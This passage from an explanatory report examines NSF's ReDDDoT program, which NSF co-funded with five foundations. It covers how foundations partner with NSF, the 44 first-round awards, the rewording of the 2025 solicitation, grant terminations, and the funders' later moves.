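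In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit that has received PIT-I Fund money, brought 32 leaders from 27 philanthropic organizations to Washington to meet 16 NSF representatives. One goal was to move from partnerships with a single foundation to partnerships with groups of foundations, of which ReDDDoT was already an example. Most of the organizations that answered a survey beforehand had little or no experience working with federal agencies.

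The Federation of American Scientists described several ways for NSF and foundations to work together. Memoranda of understanding take months to finish but speed up the work that follows. Fiscal sponsors can reconcile foundations' rules with the government's, but they add another organization to coordinate. Pooled funds spread the risk among several foundations and let them use NSF's merit review, but the members first have to agree on how to make decisions, which is hard for foundations with few staff. Participants also wanted more joint solicitations, in which NSF and foundations issue one call for proposals. ReDDDoT combined a pooled fund, a fiscal sponsor and a joint solicitation, making it one of the more elaborate arrangements available.

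Participants described several obstacles. Foundation boards hesitate to commit money when the federal share isn't guaranteed from one budget to the next. Newcomers do not know whom to call at NSF or how it makes decisions. Foundations often want results in two or three years, while NSF may support a line of research for a decade or more. Some worried that their missions and NSF's priorities no longer matched, particularly on diversity, equity and inclusion. Both sides are used to receiving proposals, so each tends to wait for the other to make one.

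The worry about equity applies especially to ReDDDoT because its funders gave social justice and the inclusion of marginalized people as reasons for joining. NSF treats donations as unconditional, so a foundation that objects to a change in the agency's priorities can do little beyond withholding its next gift.

### Do donors steer public research?

One objection to co-funding is that it lets private donors set public priorities. Taxpayers paid for at least three-quarters of ReDDDoT's first round, yet unelected foundations helped decide what the program was about. Any public money they attracted could not go to other research. Critics do not seem to have published this objection to ReDDDoT, but it applies to any program in which a small gift influences the use of a larger public budget.

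NSF's safeguards reasonably address one concern about foundation money, that donors could influence which projects are funded. Outside experts assess the proposals, NSF employees choose among them, and the law forbids donors to attach specific conditions to their gifts. A foundation would therefore have trouble using ReDDDoT to send federal money to a favored university. The safeguards would be stronger if NSF published the partners' comments and had a conflict-of-interest rule for the partners.

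Merit review does not cover the choice of topic, because it begins after NSF has decided what to ask for. Even an independent panel can only pick the best proposals on the subject it is given. The AI safety program has the same limitation. NSF wrote that the program "builds on the joint goals" of the agency and its funders, and the failures it wanted researchers to prevent included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives." That is a central concern in the field Open Philanthropy calls potential risks from advanced AI. No review panel had to decide whether the topic deserved public money, though it may well deserve it.

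Donors have limited influence over topics because NSF is free to turn them down. In ReDDDoT's case, six directorates had to agree to take part, and the subject fell within what Congress had asked TIP to do. The sums are also small. If every dollar donated to NSF in fiscal 2025 had drawn in three public dollars, as ReDDDoT's probably did, the resulting programs would have cost $104 million, or about 1.4 percent of that year's main research appropriation. Donors can therefore get a neglected subject onto NSF's agenda, but they cannot redirect the agency as a whole.

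NSF may find it harder to turn down donors if public funding shrinks. For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $3.4 billion for NSF's main research account, less than half the 2025 appropriation, and projected that donations would rise to $40 million. Donations would equal 1.2 percent of the account, more than three times their share in 2025. TIP's spending from the account would fall from $676 million to $350 million, which would give the directorate more reason to accept a donor's topic.

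## What did the money pay for, and did the partnership last?

The first round paid for 37 projects, more than half of them about AI. In September 2024 NSF announced more than $18 million for 44 teams, by its own count: 21 with planning grants, 9 with workshop grants and 14 with large three-year grants, called Phase 2 awards. The partnership is hard to trace after that. NSF opened a second competition in 2025, but the competition's public synopsis does not mention the foundations, and there is no sign of any awards from it.

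### 44 awards, 37 projects

NSF counted awards rather than projects. When several institutions work on one project, NSF can give each its own award, which it labeled "Collaborative award" in its list. Columbia, Georgetown, the University of Maryland and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center share a project on privacy in AI training data. Three universities share one on detecting manipulated media, and the Mozilla Foundation and Indiana University share one on language technology. The 14 Phase 2 awards therefore fund eight projects. New York University and North Central College are planning an AI summer institute together, so the 21 planning grants fund 20 projects.

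| Award type | Number NSF planned | Awards announced | Separate projects | Cost at the maximum grant size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning grant | 10–12 | 21 | 20 | $6 million |
| Coordination network | 2 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Workshop | 8–10 | 9 | 9 | $0.675 million |
| Phase 2 project | 8–12 | 14 | 8 | $12 million |
| Total | 28–36 | 44 | 37 | $18.675 million |

The costs in the last column are calculations, not NSF figures, but their total fits the announced "more than $18 million." If each of the 14 Phase 2 awards had reached $1.5 million, Phase 2 alone would have cost $21 million. The manipulated-media project also supports counting by project rather than by award. Rochester Institute of Technology, which leads it, reported a total of $1.5 million for all three universities, including $1,125,000 for RIT. NSF lists Michigan State's part at $225,000, which leaves $150,000 for the University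 of Mississippi.

NSF made nearly twice as many planning grants as it had announced, but funded the minimum number of Phase 2 projects it had planned. As a result, 20 teams were preparing for a Phase 2 competition that NSF had not yet opened.

NSF planned two coordination networks but announced none. TASCHA, a research group at the University of Washington, does list a coordination network grant, on AI and social justice, in *ReDDDoT Phase 1*. But the listed start date is January 1, 2024, eight days before NSF opened the competition. The entry may describe a proposal that NSF turned down, or a later award with the wrong date.

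### Who won, and for what

Most of the projects in the round were about AI. Twenty of the 37 have it in their titles, and the total is at least 22 with the projects on language and manipulated media. They range from a Carnegie Mellon planning grant on AI in transportation to a University of California, Santa Cruz project with people who stutter, for whom speech recognition often works badly. Disaster prevention was reasonably well represented, with Phase 2 projects on flood risk in Louisiana and rural power networks in Iowa. Biotechnology was also a priority area, but none of the eight Phase 2 titles is about it, though Harvard Medical School and the University of Wisconsin won planning grants on genetics and on cellular technologies for conservation.

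Universities and colleges received 38 of the 44 awards. The other six went to Data & Society, TERC, the Association of Science-Technology Centers, Development Gateway, Fred Hutchinson and Mozilla. NSF's list includes no companies, Tribal nations or government offices, though all of them could apply. The list shows only who holds each award, so some may be taking part as unpaid partners or subcontractors. Still, the result is modest for funders who wanted NSF's money to reach organizations that had never applied for it, and Mozilla and Data & Society were already known to philanthropy.

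The gap in ReDDDoT's conflict-of-interest rules applied to an actual award, Mozilla's. Ford had funded the Mozilla Foundation before and could comment on its proposal, though there is no evidence that Ford commented or that NSF favored Mozilla.

### Four of the AI projects

The privacy project is the closest of the large awards to the funders' own field. It is meant to help public interest technology organizations build AI without exposing the personal data they train it on. One of its main tools is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the results. More noise gives stronger protection but makes the model less accurate, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

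The researchers want the people affected to take part in that decision. According to NSF, they will first use interviews and observation to study how organizations make such choices now. They will then develop and test ways to involve the people affected, and build software that explains the effects of different privacy settings. Georgetown's share is $826,361, more than half of the $1.5 million maximum for a project.

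The manipulated-media project, called Varuna, is a platform for journalists and forensic analysts who need to know whether an image, recording or video is genuine. Many existing detection tools are scattered and hard to use. Users would upload a file, see which tools suit it, and get a report explaining what the results mean. The team is interviewing users about how they work and also plans training games and ethical guidance. Varuna extends RIT's earlier DeFake Project, which had already received more than $2 million from NSF and the Knight Foundation.

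Mozilla and Indiana University are making speech datasets for under-represented languages, dialects and accents of the Americas. Speech recognition works poorly for people whose speech is scarce in the training data. According to Indiana University's *Dr. Francis Tyers has received a grant from NSF agency* (2024), the partners proposed to create the recordings with the communities concerned and to teach them to use the data for their own purposes. Teaching the communities to use the data makes this a ReDDDoT project rather than ordinary data collection, because otherwise companies that build speech products could benefit most.

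Data & Society, a research institute in New York, received a planning grant to study how AI's data centers affect the places around them. It is working with Mar Hicks and Jess Reia of the University of Virginia on a two-year, $300,000 project. AI developers have begun to measure their carbon emissions but have paid much less attention to water, land and electronic waste, according to the University of Virginia's *NSF Funds Project to Examine Social, Environmental Impacts of AI*. The team planned interviews, workshops and pilot studies with affected communities to develop a method of assessing AI's impact that governments could use when writing rules.

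This project has come closest to published results. Tamara Kneese, its principal investigator according to Tech Policy Press' *Tamara Kneese*, published several pieces on related subjects in 2025. With Emma Strubell, Kneese wrote a policy memo recommending that governments measure the full range of AI's environmental impacts, including those on communities near data centers. Kneese also wrote *Turning the Tide*, a report on climate-conscious technology workers, according to Data & Society's *Our Year in Review*. The report probably came out of a study of sustainability staff and worker activists in the technology industry, which Data & Society had described as partly funded by the NSF grant. The Internet Society Foundation also helped pay for that work, so the results cannot be attributed to NSF funding alone.

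The other three projects have no known published findings. The privacy and manipulated-media grants run until September 2027, so it is too early to call them failures. It is also too early to say whether any of this work has changed how a company or public agency builds technology.

### The 2025 competition

When NSF announced the first awards, it said it expected to hold another round. It opened that round in April 2025, with a deadline of July 8. The new solicitation, NSF 25-536, offered $12 million for an estimated 31 grants, according to HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*. Applicants could propose an "Execute" project of up to $1.5 million, an "Explore" project of up to $300,000, or a workshop of up to $75,000. These sizes match the old Phase 2, planning and workshop grants, but the new round no longer included coordination networks.

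The 2024 synopsis named all five foundations, but the 2025 one names none. The University of Utah's *NSF Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* has the same text, so HigherGov is unlikely to have removed the names.

NSF also changed how it described the program's purpose:

| 2024 synopsis | 2025 synopsis |
|---|---|
| Empower communities, "including economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations" | Empower "all Americans" |
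| Create "broad and inclusive communities of interest" | Create "broad communities of interest" |
| Disaster work may include climate change mitigation and environmental sustainability | No mention of climate or sustainability |
| Collaboration with five named funders | No funders named |

After these edits, NSF still held to the program's central idea that teams should build ethical, legal and social considerations and "community values" into technology from the start. But Ford and its partners had joined largely to help the people NSF no longer singled out. The new wording matches NSF's April 18 statement of priorities (NSF, 2025), under which efforts to broaden participation in science must create opportunities for "all Americans everywhere" and must not favor some groups over others.

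The smaller budget may also be a sign that the program had lost its private money but kept its public money. It was $4 million below the minimum that MeriTalk had reported for a second round, which is exactly the size of the PIT-I Fund's grant. But NSF had plenty of other reasons to spend less in 2025.

The foundations were most likely not partners in the second round, though the synopsis does not prove this. NSF could have named them elsewhere in the solicitation, or used money left over from their first gift, since donations to NSF do not expire. Neither NSF nor any of the five foundations seems to have announced an end to the partnership.

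The Ford Foundation, at least, was still interested in the fall of 2024. It posted the announcement of the first awards on its website and made another grant to the PIT-I Fund that October. If Ford did leave the partnership, it probably did so after that.

The second round's July 2025 deadline was awkward for the teams with planning grants. Those grants could last two years, and a team that used all of that time would have finished more than a year after the deadline. NSF also planned to fund only six to eight Execute projects, according to GrantExec's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) Program*, so most of the 20 planning teams would not have received Execute funding even if nobody else had applied.

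It is unclear whether anyone won an award in the 2025 round. No list of awards or cancellation notice has turned up. NSF may have made awards without publicizing them, in which case its award database would show them.

It is unclear whether ReDDDoT is still active. NSF had marked the program's page "Archived" by May 2026, but that page describes only the 2024 competition, so the label does not show that NSF has closed the program. There is no known call for proposals after NSF 25-536. If NSF closes its social science directorate, ReDDDoT will lose one of the six directorates that backed its first round.

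### NSF's grant terminations

NSF had canceled 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion by May 21, 2025, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. The agency said the canceled awards no longer fit its priorities, and it listed diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice, and misinformation among the subjects affected. It did not allow appeals.

Several ReDDDoT projects were close to those subjects. Harvard Medical School's planning grant was for "Cultivating Equity and Ethics in Genetics Innovation," and Harvard itself was a target, with nearly 200 of the canceled grants, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Data & Society was studying environmental harm to communities, and Arizona State University had a workshop on Indigenous approaches to computing. Varuna was also at some risk, because NSF had said it would not support research on combating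 misinformation that could be used to infringe on Americans' free speech.

It is unclear whether NSF canceled any ReDDDoT grants. In August 2026, award records still listed Georgetown's part of the privacy project and Michigan State's part of Varuna as active, with their original end dates in 2027. Varuna's survival suggests that NSF did not treat every project about deceptive media as research on misinformation, but it does not show whether the Harvard grant, the one most at risk of cancellation, also survived.

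NSF's own list of terminations is not enough to check the status of the remaining awards. Ross (2026) noted in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* in May 2026 that NSF had not updated the list since June 2025. Courts have also restored some grants, including many at the University of California, whose campuses held four of the ReDDDoT awards, so a grant could have been canceled and then revived. In April 2026 NSF also suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, and those suspensions do not appear in public grant records.

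### What the funders did next

In July 2025, NSF was still inviting philanthropies to propose partnerships, and two months later it met funders at the Washington summit. Foundations there were worried about NSF's priorities on equity. That would be an obvious reason for ReDDDoT's five partners to hold back, but none of them has publicly given it as a reason.

Ford and Siegel have since joined in funding Humanity AI, a venture that does not include NSF. Its planned spending averages $100 million a year, more than five times what NSF and its partners together spent on ReDDDoT's first round. Both programs address whether AI serves the public, but neither Ford nor Siegel appears to have described Humanity AI as a replacement for ReDDDoT.

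Schmidt Sciences' AI safety research program is much smaller than Humanity AI, but its budget is two and a half times the PIT-I Fund's whole grant to NSF.
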